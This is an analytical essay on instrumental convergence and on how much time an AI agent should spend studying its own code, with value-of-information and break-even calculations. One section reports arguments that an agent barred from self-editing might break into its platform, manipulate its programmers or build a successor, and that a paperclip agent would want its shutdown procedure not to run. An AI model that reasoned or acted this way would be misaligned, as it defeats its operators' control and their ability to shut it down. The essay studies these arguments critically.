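# How much an AI agent should invest in understanding itself

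## What an AI agent could know about itself

An AI agent's self-knowledge is the true, usable information it has about its own code, abilities, goals or future choices. Interest in it grew out of an older interest in self-improving machines. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1966 about machines that design more capable successors, and in 1987 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described learning systems that generate and evaluate modified descendants of themselves. Researchers now build such systems around language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that work, describes self-improvement as a system's capacity to inspect, evaluate and deliberately modify its own workings. Inspection takes time and computation that the agent could have spent on its task.

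An agent might have 1,000 hours of computer time to transcribe as many scanned pages from an archive as it can. At 1,000 pages an hour, it will finish a million if it starts at once. It could instead spend the first 50 hours studying its own program. If it finds that the program reloads the same dictionary for every page, and fixing this makes it a fifth faster, it will transcribe 1,140,000 pages in the remaining 950 hours. If it finds nothing to improve, it will transcribe only 950,000. The agent has to decide how long to study its program, and which parts to study, before it knows whether it will find an improvement.

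An agent here is a system that chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve its goals. Computer scientists often use the word more loosely. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, apply it to any physical entity that one wishes to view in terms of its perceptions and actions. A final goal is something the agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with a final goal. For the transcriber, finished pages are the final goal and speed is an instrumental one. Final goals could be almost anything. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an artificial intelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that calculates digits of pi forever. Instrumental goals vary less, since some of them help with many different final goals in many different situations. Bostrom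 calls these convergent, and Stephen Omohundro, in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), counted detailed self-understanding among them.

If thinking took no time or computation, the transcriber would study itself completely before starting work. But it is a bounded agent, with limited time, memory and computation, as is every agent that anyone could build. Russell and Subramanian argue that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. They give the example of a chess program that would pick the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They propose replacing perfect rationality with bounded optimality. An agent is bounded optimal if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment. The transcriber with the dictionary fault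 is not bounded optimal, because a better program for its machine exists.

Self-optimisation is an agent's attempt to get closer to such a program by changing its own software, parameters or procedures to serve its goals better. Self-investigation is spending time or computation to gain self-knowledge. The two often go together, but an agent could make changes at random, keep whichever ones raise its page count, and learn very little about why they work. *Convergent strategies of self-modification*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes a case that involves even less understanding. A system that optimises for some result may in effect optimise an internal property that affects the result, without any explicit model of the connection. So an agent that has decided to improve itself must still decide how much to find out first.

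### Four objects of self-knowledge

An AI transcriber could want to know how its code works, how well it performs, what its goals are, or what it will choose in a new situation. People call all of these "self-understanding", but an agent could know a lot about one of them and nothing about the others.

Some definitions from Russell and Subramanian help distinguish them. They describe an agent from the outside by its agent function, f: Oᵗ → A, which assigns an action to every history of percepts up to a time t. A program inside the agent computes this function on a particular machine. While the program is still working, the agent's action is a null action, meaning it does nothing yet. The dictionary fault therefore appears in the transcriber's function as a short delay before each page. The function doesn't show what causes the delay. To identify the cause, the agent has to know something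 about its program, such as how its code works.

How well an agent performs also depends on its surroundings. The same transcriber may make almost no mistakes on typed forms but misread one date in thirty in handwritten letters. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) uses the term metacognitive knowledge for an agent's assessment of its capabilities, of what tasks demand, and of the learning strategies available to it. One of the paper's examples is Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft and uses a record of the skills it has acquired to decide what to attempt next. The paper contrasts Voyager with STaR, a method in which a language model attempts problems and then trains on the attempts that led to right answers. The STaR model improves without assessing its own abilities, because a procedure that its designers fixed in advance determines what it works on.

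An agent could be ignorant of its goals even though it chooses by them. Bostrom remarks that people often let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are, and the designers of a software agent may have built its goals into it only implicitly. For example, an agent that transcribes pages may have no instructions on whether a page counts as transcribed if a third of it was illegible and the agent guessed. Its behaviour will still imply an answer, since it will either guess and move on or stop and mark the gap, and it could do this for a million pages without having represented the question.

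In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the agent's future choice is the value of its function for a history that has not happened yet. The agent's plans can depend on predicting this choice. Suppose the transcriber rushes through the early pages because it expects to spend its last 100 hours checking them. If it would in fact spend those hours on new pages, it has planned around a false belief about itself. To avoid such mistakes, an agent needs a self-model, a representation of itself (exact or approximate) from which it can predict what it will do or how a change would affect it. An agent cannot always get this prediction just by reading its own code, because sometimes there is no quicker way to find out what a program will do than to run it.

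### Reading, measuring and introspecting

An agent can get at these things by reading its code, by measuring its own behaviour, or by introspection.

The transcriber would probably find the dictionary fault within minutes by reading its code. It could also learn how the program handles cases it has never met, such as a blank page. But it could not learn its error rate on handwritten dates from the code alone, because that rate also depends on the pages in the archive. To measure it, the transcriber would have to transcribe several hundred pages that already have correct transcriptions and count its errors.

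*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for researchers who study AI models. Behavioural study looks only at a model's outputs on a finite set of test inputs, while mechanistic study examines the internal computations that produce those outputs. The paper describes the main weakness of behavioural study, which is that two models can behave identically on every test while one relies on sound general features and the other on shortcuts that fail when the inputs change. An agent that measures itself has the same problem. If one clerk wrote all the test pages, a good score might mean that the transcriber reads handwriting well or only that it reads this clerk's handwriting well.

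Introspection means access to one's own internal states by some route other than watching one's behaviour or reading one's code from outside. For example, a person can usually tell that she is unsure of a name without observing her own hesitation or scanning her brain. The obvious way to try to get a language model to introspect is to ask it about its last answer. Such attempts rest on what Barez and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model may have information about its own internals that would be hard to recover by outside analysis. A fluent reply does not establish this, because the model has learned from many human explanations and can produce a fitting one without introspecting. Experiments are needed to test whether models do more than this, and the results so far are mixed.

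The three routes do not match up neatly with the four objects. The transcriber could have noticed the dictionary fault by timing each stage of its work, without reading any of its code. It could estimate its error rate by introspection, if its feeling of confidence (or whatever plays that role in it) rose and fell with its accuracy. Which route takes the least effort depends on the object and on what kind of code the agent consists of.

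### Scaffold and weights

The phrase "its own code" is clear enough for an ordinary program, but for an agent built on a language model it can mean two things, and the agent's relation to each is very different.

The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the neural network behaves, and a large model has billions of them. The scaffold, which some engineers call a harness, is the ordinary program around the model. It gives the model instructions, memory and tools, and controls the order in which things happen. Liu and van der Schaar trace an agent's behaviour to both: the weights of the underlying model and the agent's source code, including the standing instructions the model receives at the start of each task.

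A language-model agent with the right permissions can read and edit its scaffold as it would any other software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which agents did this. The starting agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent, which reviewed logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposed a new feature for itself, and wrote that feature into its own code, so each round involved both measuring and reading. The agents could edit only their scaffolds. The language model stayed frozen, and the agents could not change the procedure that picked which of them would modify itself. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that also rewrite the scripts that train their models, but they left this for later work because of the computation it would take.

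A scaffold developed with one model can even work with another. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports a system of the same family that evolved a scaffold around Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The same scaffold, moved to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solved 96.9% of Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages. It is unclear from that figure alone how much the scaffold contributed and how much the new model did.

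An agent that can read its scaffold may still not know what the scaffold does. Part of the scaffold is written in English, and the effect of each sentence depends on how the weights respond to it. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. The transcriber can see the words "work carefully" in its instructions, but it can't tell from reading them whether they change its transcription, because that depends on the weights.

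An agent with access to the file containing its model's weights can copy it, and can train the model further, which changes the numbers without anyone having to understand them. (Many agents have no such access and only exchange text with a model on a company's servers.) But the agent cannot read the file as a program. The program that applies the weights is short and readable. In the usual design, one of its standard steps computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the list of numbers that represents the text at that point, σ is a simple fixed function, and the remaining letters stand for blocks of weights. Anyone who knows some linear algebra can follow this line, but it doesn't show whether a model can read old handwriting, for example, because models with and without that ability use the same line and differ only in the values of the W's and b's. Listing what each unit in the network is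 for doesn't work either, since, as Barez and colleagues explain, a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's weights compute. Barez and colleagues, who surveyed the field up to the middle of 2026, conclude that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour, and that the more detailed methods still need too much computation to use on the largest models. One of these methods can take thousands of hours of processor time even on a model with nine billion weights. Barez and colleagues also report that AI agents investigating other models have so far gained no clear advantage from tools for examining those models' internals.

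The transcriber's two defects therefore call for different treatment. The dictionary fault is in the scaffold, where the agent can find the lines responsible and delete them. Its trouble with handwritten dates is very likely in the weights. The agent can measure that trouble precisely and may be able to reduce it with training, but it can't look up the cause in a file.

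## The argument that almost any agent wants to understand itself

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that goal-seeking AI systems will try to model their own operation and to improve themselves. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that a system will have them unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom thinks the word unhelpful, because it suggests an inner tug of the kind that people feel. Most people have good reason to fill out a tax return, he points out, but nobody would normally say that they have a drive to do it. The argument needs only a reason of that kind. It runs roughly as follows:

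1. An agent looks ahead and takes the actions that it expects to serve its goals best.
2. Some of the actions open to it change its own software or hardware, and these changes last.
3. A good change therefore helps the agent over its whole future, and a bad one harms it over its whole future.
4. To tell good changes from bad ones, the agent needs a model of itself.
5. So an agent without a good model of itself has a strong reason to make one.

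Omohundro (2008) draws this conclusion for almost all AIs. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, applies it to systems with any goal and any design, including neural networks, theorem provers and a robot that only plays chess.

The argument is too broad, because foresight alone doesn't give an agent a reason to understand itself. A chess program that searches through millions of positions looks ahead only at the board. It doesn't consider rewriting its search routine, so its foresight gives it no reason to find out how the routine works. According to Arbital, the agent must also understand that it has code and that the code bears on its goals. One of Arbital's examples is an agent that makes paperclips and has a shutdown procedure in its code. Once this agent understands that running the procedure would mean fewer paperclips, it has a reason to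 want the procedure not to run, even though nobody gave it a goal concerning its code.

An agent can have a reason to understand itself even if it isn't permitted to edit itself. According to Arbital, such an agent might break into the platform it runs on, manipulate its programmers into changing its code, or build a second agent with the code it prefers. Omohundro expects an intelligent system to treat any barrier to accessing its machine code as a problem to solve.

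Steps 2 and 3 depend on how much future the agent has. In the talk, Omohundro says that a system with more efficient algorithms will perform better "forever", but most agents have limited time. If the transcriber has 1,000 hours left, spending 50 hours finding and fixing the dictionary fault lets it transcribe 140,000 more pages. If it has only 100 hours left, the same work cuts its output from 100,000 pages to 60,000. The work would be worth doing in that case only if later copies of the transcriber inherited the repair and their pages also counted towards its goal.

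Omohundro is most concerned about a change that subtly alters the agent's goals, so that it spends the rest of its future working towards something it does not now want. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, thinks dangers of this kind make self-improvement less likely than most models assume. Other bad changes may do less harm than step 3 suggests, because a careful agent can keep a copy of its old program and restore it when its page count drops. A backup helps less when the agent's goal has changed. If an edit makes the transcriber count every page as finished after one quick pass, its page count will rise, and the edited transcriber will see no reason to restore the old version.

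This also limits step 4. An agent can tell good changes from bad ones by trying them, as long as any harm shows up quickly and in something it measures. For other changes, where harm could be slow or unmeasured, it needs a model of itself. That model might not need much detail if the agent only uses it to list the parts of its program that are unsafe to experiment with.

The earlier steps don't fully support the word "strong" in step 5, because they don't establish that the agent will find large improvements, or find them in reasonable time. Omohundro mentions only once in the talk that self-improvement might take too many resources, when he discusses irrational preferences. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources. Rivals who notice such a weakness will exploit it. He argues that a system that examines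 itself would also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, and would have an incentive to remove all of them "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". The same condition should apply to self-modelling in general, because an agent that is tracing its own code isn't doing anything else. But Omohundro says, without that condition, that virtually every system will have a strong drive to model itself very carefully.

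### Cognitive enhancement and its limits

Bostrom discusses five convergent instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Self-knowledge is not on the list, but it could count as part of cognitive enhancement, since he argues that better reasoning tends to improve an agent's decisions and that agents will value many kinds of information for similar reasons. It could also count as part of better technology. One of his examples there is a software agent that values more efficient algorithms because they let its mental functions run faster on the same hardware. In either case, the agent has reason to want a piece of self-knowledge only if the knowledge helps it do something.

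This makes his claim narrower than Omohundro's. He notes that, in the usual formal models, information that will never affect an agent's decisions has no value to it. The transcriber might discover that two engineers wrote its page-numbering routine and that one of them preferred short variable names. This self-knowledge would be true and detailed, but the transcriber would have no use for it.

Bostrom also gives reasons why an agent might not seek useful knowledge. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. This applies especially to self-knowledge, because the engineers who built an agent may already know where its program wastes time, and asking them could take only a minute. An agent may also have final goals that involve not knowing something, or may do better in its dealings with others if it lacks certain knowledge.

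Bostrom takes a different view of irrationality from Omohundro's. If an agent's beliefs break the rules of probability, a clever bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom replies that an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that has a policy of never betting, loses little by leaving some of its beliefs incoherent, and saves the effort of sorting them out. The transcriber's estimates of how long various kinds of page will take may be inconsistent, but if nobody can profit from this and its schedule works well enough, it should probably carry on transcribing.

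Acquiring knowledge takes time, and keeping it takes memory and processing. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself there permanently. It then has less need to process complex information, and it digests part of its own brain. An agent could similarly discard a self-model it no longer needs. A detailed model of its own program may be useful to the transcriber while it is choosing its settings. Once it has chosen them and has only typed forms left to transcribe, it could delete the model and use the memory for pages.

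Bostrom expects a rational agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly in one case: when there is little or no limit to how far it could advance its final goals, and it could become the first superintelligence, meaning a system far more intelligent than any human. Such an agent might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the future as it prefers. If it wants to calculate digits of pi, for example, it could use almost any amount of extra ability to calculate more digits. Enhancement is so valuable in this case because the goal is so large and the agent has no rival, and few agents will meet both conditions. Even this agent might not put much of its effort into understanding itself, since buying more computers might enhance it faster.

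### What an agent can lose by learning

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formalizes the claim that information is useful for almost any goal. The paper is mainly about power, but its results also cover information, including what an agent gains by improving its cognition to learn more from evidence it already has.

In Tarsney's model, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. Each strategy gives it a lottery, a probability for every outcome, and the agent picks a strategy with the highest expected utility. To represent knowing nothing about what the agent wants, Tarsney draws its utility function at random, favouring no outcome in advance and ruling out no pattern of preferences except indifference to everything. A goal is weakly convergent if this random agent is at least as likely to take a branch that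 ranks higher by that goal as one that ranks lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take the higher branch, and absolutely convergent if the agent takes it with probability 1.

Suppose someone offers the transcriber an edit to its program. The edit is equally likely to halve the transcriber's speed or increase it by a fifth, and the transcriber can examine the edit before deciding whether to apply it.

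| Strategy | Pages if examining is free | Average | Pages if examining takes 50 hours | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the program alone | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Apply the edit unexamined | 1,200,000 or 500,000 | 850,000 | 1,200,000 or 500,000 | 850,000 |
| Examine it, apply it only if it is faster | 1,200,000 or 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,140,000 or 950,000 | 1,045,000 |
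| Examine it, apply it only if it is slower | 1,000,000 or 500,000 | 750,000 | 950,000 or 475,000 | 712,500 |

If examining the edit uses no resources, the transcriber loses nothing by doing so, because it can always ignore what it finds. It can still choose either of the first two lotteries, and it gains two more. Tarsney makes this argument for information in general, and it is closely related to a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1966. The argument also applies to agents that don't want many pages. If these four lotteries were its only options, an agent that wanted as few pages as possible would also gain by examining the edit, and an agent that wanted exactly a million pages would neither gain nor lose.

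Tarsney proves five propositions about choices between branches:

1. If one branch offers every lottery that another offers, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it. If it offers others as well, the agent is more likely to choose it, though not certain to.
2. If the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, because whatever it wants, it can now do slightly better.
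3. If one branch offers every lottery that another offers only after the outcomes have swapped labels, the agent is at least as likely to choose it, but need not be more likely to.
4. If it extends that relabelled set in every direction, the agent is more likely to choose it, though again not certain to.
5. No convergent goal, whether power or anything else, ranks every pair of branches.

His claim about information depends on the first two. Because some information adds no new lotteries, only the weakest result is guaranteed when information is free, which is that a random agent is at least as likely to take it as to refuse it.

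The model also assumes the agent is certain that its utilities will not change and that it will keep maximising expected utility. This is reasonable for an agent that is only reading about itself, but less reasonable for one that is about to edit itself, because an edit could damage its goals or its judgement. Omohundro thinks this risk is why the agent should study itself. The propositions therefore support acquiring self-knowledge better than they support acting on it.

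They also stop applying once examining the edit takes 50 hours. A transcriber whose goal is to deliver as many pages as possible should still examine it, which yields 1,045,000 pages on average. But a transcriber whose only goal is to deliver at least a million pages should leave its program alone, because it is then certain to succeed, while examining the edit gives it at best a one-half chance. Examining the edit now rules out the lottery that guarantees a million pages, so neither branch offers every lottery that the other does.

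In cases like this the choice depends on what the agent wants, as Tarsney's proof of the fifth proposition illustrates. With four possible outcomes, one branch might let the agent rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half and leave a sixth for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with the other three prefers the first branch, because it is certain to get an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is a half instead of a third. An agent's options for studying itself could differ similarly. One search might rule out a disastrous fault, and another might make a rare success more likely. Without knowing the agent's goals, we could not say which it would choose, or whether it would choose either over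 getting on with its work.

Tarsney accepts that information is never, or almost never, free. He compares his results to theorems about infinitely repeated games, which help us understand real games even though no real game is infinite. Treating information as free seems a fair approximation for self-knowledge that takes almost no effort, such as noting the time after each page. It is a much worse approximation for an agent that wants to trace what billions of weights compute.

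Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects more generally to a similar definition of power: an ability that has no drawbacks is bound to be useful, so proving its usefulness is easy and uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his first two propositions are elementary but still have consequences. For example, if a branch is better in every direction, any agent in the model will accept a small enough risk to reach it. How small depends on the agent's utilities, and Tarsney doesn't give a figure.

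### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reads Bostrom's thesis as claiming both that some things are useful for almost every goal and that almost every agent will pursue them. He argues that the second claim does not follow from the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. People who do pursue money mostly pursue a moderate amount of it. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, which requires them to pursue power to an extreme degree.

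His bank example has less force against self-knowledge. A transcriber that reads its own code takes nothing from anyone and usually gives up only time. The objection is stronger when the agent would have to bypass a barrier to read the code. An agent that also cares about its operators' instructions has a reason not to break into the platform it runs on, and may decide to stay ignorant. Omohundro's prediction that systems will work around such barriers is therefore less well supported than his prediction that they will study what they can already see.

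Thorstad also objects to arguments that count possible goals. Some theorems about power shuffle an agent's values among the outcomes and show that most of the shuffled versions favour keeping options open. Thorstad, for example, values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers on paper is no evidence of what he will do, or even that he could easily have turned out differently. The objection also limits what we can predict from a random agent like Tarsney's, and Tarsney himself says he has given no argument that real AI systems will have anything close to random goals.

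Omohundro's own argument avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on counting goals. It applies to each agent separately. If an agent's program affects its results and the agent could change that program, it has a reason to know how the program works. But the argument assumes that the agent reasons from its goals to the means of achieving them, and Thorstad notes that this may not describe artificial agents well. Current systems that examine themselves provide little evidence either way. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine went through their own logs because the surrounding system made them do so in every round, and they might never have done it otherwise.

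To test convergence, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, picks her desires at random from all possible desires, and calculates what she is likely to choose. He finds that she is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include self-improvement. Even the biases he does find could be slight. He counts Sia as biased towards one of N options if her chance of choosing it is greater than 1/N, so with five options, a 25% chance would count.

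A good reply is that random desires are too disorderly to represent the goals of real agents. In the calculation, knowing how much Sia likes one possible world doesn't help predict how much she likes any other. But an agent that prefers 1,100,000 pages to a million very probably prefers 1,200,000 to either. Extra ability helps such an agent go further in a direction it already favours. With this reply, however, the argument needs an assumption about what agents want, so we can no longer say that it holds for nearly all possible goals.

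In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only by comparison with some other action. He considers several baselines against which an action might make a goal more likely to be achieved, such as doing nothing, and finds counterexamples to each. To show why the comparison matters, he describes a man called Brett, who is more likely to get whatever he wants by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This is no reason to fear Brett unless those are likely to be his only options.

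Sharadin is writing about agents that acquire extreme amounts of resources, but his question also applies to self-investigation. Omohundro's premises give an agent with almost any goal some reason to study itself rather than sit idle. They don't settle whether it does better to study itself than to work, or to study itself for 50 hours rather than one.

Sharadin adds that some goals are too easy for extra resources to make any difference. If he wants to buy a stick of gum, he is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Having something also differs from pursuing it, and he says he would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Most agents would presumably be glad to be given a complete and accurate manual to their own program, but they may not want to write it themselves, because that takes time and may fail.

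Bostrom answers the point about easy goals with the example of an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. The agent could keep checking that it had really made 32, and each check would make it slightly more certain. It might check its own counting routine for the same reason. But he says this holds only while the agent has no better use for its resources. If checking has any downside that matters to the agent, another check will eventually not be worth making.

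A better reply to Sharadin is that agents really do have to choose between studying themselves and working. Brett will probably never have to choose between people and poison, but an agent with a long task can nearly always choose between starting at once and first looking at its own program for a few minutes. Those few minutes will often be worthwhile. Sharadin does not deny that agents could have such reasons, and suspects only that the ones in Bostrom's argument are usually very weak.

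The argument therefore shows that an agent has some reason to learn more about itself if it plans ahead, knows that its code affects its results, and has a fair amount of work left to do. It doesn't show how strong that reason is, which could justify spending a minute of the transcriber's time or 300 hours. To find out which, the transcriber would have to estimate how likely it is to discover a fault, how many more pages it could transcribe after the repair, and how long the search would take.

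## What an investigation of oneself is worth

Decision theorists combine estimates of this kind in the value of information, which is how well an agent expects to do if it decides with a piece of information, minus how well it expects to do if it decides without it. Suppose the transcriber could learn the answer to a question E about itself, such as whether an edit would make it faster. P(e) is the probability that it gives to an answer e. EU(a) is the expected utility of an option a as things stand, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of that option once the agent has learned e. The value of the information is

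V(E) = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a).

To calculate this value, the agent works out how well its best option would do after each possible answer, averages the results, weighted by the answers' probabilities, and subtracts what its best option would achieve now. For the edit that might either speed the transcriber up or slow it down, the average was 1,100,000 pages and the present figure was 1,000,000. Learning which it would do is therefore worth 100,000 pages, or 100 hours of work at the transcriber's present speed.

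Under the usual assumptions, free information never has a negative value. I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, which the philosopher Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out together with its presuppositions. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, had reached the same result decades before Good, in a note that appeared only sixty years after his death. The proof takes four steps:

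1. What the agent now expects from any option a is the average of what it would expect from a after each possible answer: EU(a) = Σₑ P(e) EU(a | e).
2. After any answer e, the agent's best option is at least as good as a: max_b EU(b | e) ≥ EU(a | e).
3. Multiplying both sides by P(e) and adding up over all the answers gives Σₑ P(e) max_b EU(b | e) ≥ EU(a).
4. This holds for every option a, including the one the agent would choose now, so V(E) ≥ 0.

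The value is exactly zero when some option would remain best whatever the answer turned out to be.

Step 1 assumes that the agent will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability, and that looking for the answer doesn't change anything that the success of its options depends on. Step 2 assumes that it will then choose the best option. Bostrom mentions two further idealisations: that the agent doesn't value knowledge (or ignorance) for its own sake, and that other agents can't see what it knows. Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false as a general claim, and when one of these assumptions fails, an agent can lose by learning something about itself even if learning it takes no time or other resources. The assumptions seem safe enough for a transcriber that wants to know why its program is slow, but looking for the answer takes time that it could otherwise spend transcribing.

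### The break-even share

An agent can calculate the most effort it should put into getting such an answer. The rule below is simple arithmetic for the transcriber's case and does not come from the literature.

Suppose the transcriber has B hours left and could spend c of them studying one part of its program, which takes up a share f of its running time. With probability p, the study will show it how to make that part run s times as fast. Otherwise the program stays as it was. The whole program speeds up by less than the part does, and computer scientists calculate the overall speed-up A with Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument behind it in 1967:

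A = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

In the denominator, 1 − f is the time the rest of the program still takes, and f/s is the new time for the improved part. If the transcriber spends 40% of its time cleaning up scanned images and makes the cleaning twice as fast, a job that took 100 minutes will take 60 + 20 = 80 minutes, so A is 100/80 = 1.25.

The average gain in speed is g = p(A − 1). If the transcriber investigates, it expects to do as much in its remaining B − c hours as it would have done in (B − c)(1 + g) hours at its old speed. If it doesn't investigate, it has B hours at its old speed. Investigating therefore pays when (B − c)(1 + g) is greater than B, which rearranges to

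c/B < g/(1 + g).

The right-hand side is the break-even share, the largest fraction of its remaining budget that the agent can spend on the investigation without expecting to lose by it. If the investigation took no time, it would be worth gB hours of work. The break-even time is slightly less than that, because the agent could have spent those hours using the faster program. For example, the answer about the edit was worth 100 hours of work when it took no time to get, but the transcriber should spend at most 91 hours getting it.

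With even odds of success, studying the image-cleaning routine has a break-even share of about 11%. Other cases come out very differently:

| Share of running time studied (f) | Speed-up of that part (s) | Chance of success (p) | Overall speed-up (A) | Break-even share | Most worth paying out of 1,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 2 | 50% | 1.25 | 11.1% | 111 hours |
| 40% | 2 | 10% | 1.25 | 2.4% | 24 hours |
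| 40% | 10 | 50% | 1.56 | 22.0% | 220 hours |
| 40% | unlimited | certain | 1.67 | 40% | 400 hours |
| 4% | 2 | 50% | 1.02 | 1.0% | 10 hours |
| 4% | unlimited | certain | 1.04 | 4% | 40 hours |

In the rows with certain success and unlimited speed-up, the break-even share equals f. This holds for any f, because when the part takes no time, A is 1/(1 − f), which makes g equal to f/(1 − f) and g/(1 + g) equal to f. The agent can't save more time on a part than the part was taking. So if the transcriber knows only that its page-numbering routine takes 4% of its time, it can turn down any plan to spend more than 40 of its 1,000 hours speeding that routine up.

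The rule also applies to the transcriber's choice of whether to spend 50 of its 1,000 hours looking for the dictionary fault. Reloading the dictionary takes a sixth of its time, so removing the fault would make it a fifth faster. The search would use 5% of the available hours and is worthwhile only if the chance of finding the fault is above about 26%.

The limit f does little to restrain an agent that could improve everything it does at once. If f is 1 and the agent sees a 1% chance of becoming ten times as fast, g is 0.09 and the break-even share is about 8%. If the chance were 50%, the agent could spend over 80% of its budget on the search and still expect to gain. So an agent that believes there is a much better algorithm for its whole task has a strong reason to look for it, but how strong depends almost entirely on p, the probability of success, which the agent probably can't estimate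 well. When g is small, the break-even share is roughly proportional to p, so an agent whose estimate of p is twice the true value will be willing to spend nearly twice as much as it should.

So far we have assumed that an unsuccessful investigation wastes only the hours it took. But the agent may also change itself based on a wrong conclusion and do damage. Suppose that with probability d the change ruins the agent, so that it produces nothing for the rest of its time. Its average gain is then p(A − 1) − d. In the image-cleaning case p(A − 1) is 0.125, so a 12.5% risk of ruin cancels the gain, and the investigation isn't worth even an hour if the agent will act on it regardless. In the page-numbering case a risk of about 1% is enough to cancel the gain.

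The agent can reduce the effect of d by keeping a backup, as long as something outside the agent can restore it if the agent stops working. If a broken edit becomes apparent within ten hours, a 12.5% chance of one means an average loss of 1.25 hours, which hardly affects the decision. The full loss applies only when nobody notices the harm, or when the agent no longer regards it as harm.

### Longer tasks and shared results

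The break-even share is a fraction of the hours an agent has left, so the break-even number of hours grows with the length of the task. With g at 0.125, an agent breaks even at 11 hours of investigation if it has 100 hours left, 111 if it has 1,000 and 1,111 if it has 10,000.

Copies have a similar effect. Suppose that N copies of the transcriber each have B hours, and that one copy investigates for c hours while the others keep working. All of them then use the result. The gain is g(B − c) hours of work for each of the N copies, and the cost is the c hours that the investigating copy didn't work. The investigation pays if

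c < NBg/(1 + Ng).

With B at 1,000 hours and g at 0.125, a copy working alone can spend up to 111 hours on the investigation. One of ten copies can spend up to about 556 hours, and one of a hundred up to about 926. This limit never reaches 1,000 hours, because the other copies need time to use what the investigator finds. If the copies can divide the investigation, a hundred could together spend up to 11,111 of their 100,000 hours on it.

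Copies also make it easier to test a dangerous edit. One copy can run the edited program while the rest keep running the old one, and if the edited copy soon fails, the group loses one worker in a hundred. But sharing results helps only if the copies do similar work. A fix for reading old handwriting is of little use to copies that transcribe typed forms.

The rule assumes that the agent wants as much work done as possible. It doesn't fit the transcriber that cares only about reaching a million pages and is already certain to get there. The rule also assumes that investigating displaces work, which isn't true of an agent that has to wait for someone to load the next box of documents. During that wait, an investigation displaces almost no work, so Good's theorem applies almost unchanged.

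### Measuring before reading

The easiest quantity in the rule for an agent to measure is usually f. The transcriber can record when each routine starts and stops, as programmers do when they profile a program. Guessing would work poorly because running time is very unevenly spread. In a 1971 study of Fortran programs, the computer scientist Donald Knuth found that less than 4% of a program generally accounted for more than half of its running time.

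Suppose the transcriber has ten routines. One takes 40% of its time and the other nine take a little under 7% each, but it doesn't know which is which. Studying any one of them would take 20 hours and have an even chance of making that routine twice as fast. If it picks a routine at random, it expects to do the equivalent of about 1,007 hours of work, barely more than if it hadn't investigated. If it first spends an hour timing all ten and then studies the slowest, it expects about 1,101 hours, which is about 94 more than if it picks at random.

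The transcriber could do the same with mistakes by counting its errors by type, even before it has any idea why it makes them. If misread handwritten dates cause 30% of the errors, a complete fix would remove that 30%. But the cause is very likely in the weights, where an investigation takes longer and is less likely to lead to a repair. If fixing a fault in its weights would increase the transcriber's useful output by a quarter, but it has only a 2% chance of working out how, the break-even share is half a percent, or 5 hours in 1,000.

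A large f doesn't guarantee a large gain. The image-cleaning routine may take 40% of the time because cleaning images is hard and the routine already does it well. The agent can time a routine to learn where an improvement would matter, but it has to read the code or try alternatives to learn whether one is possible.

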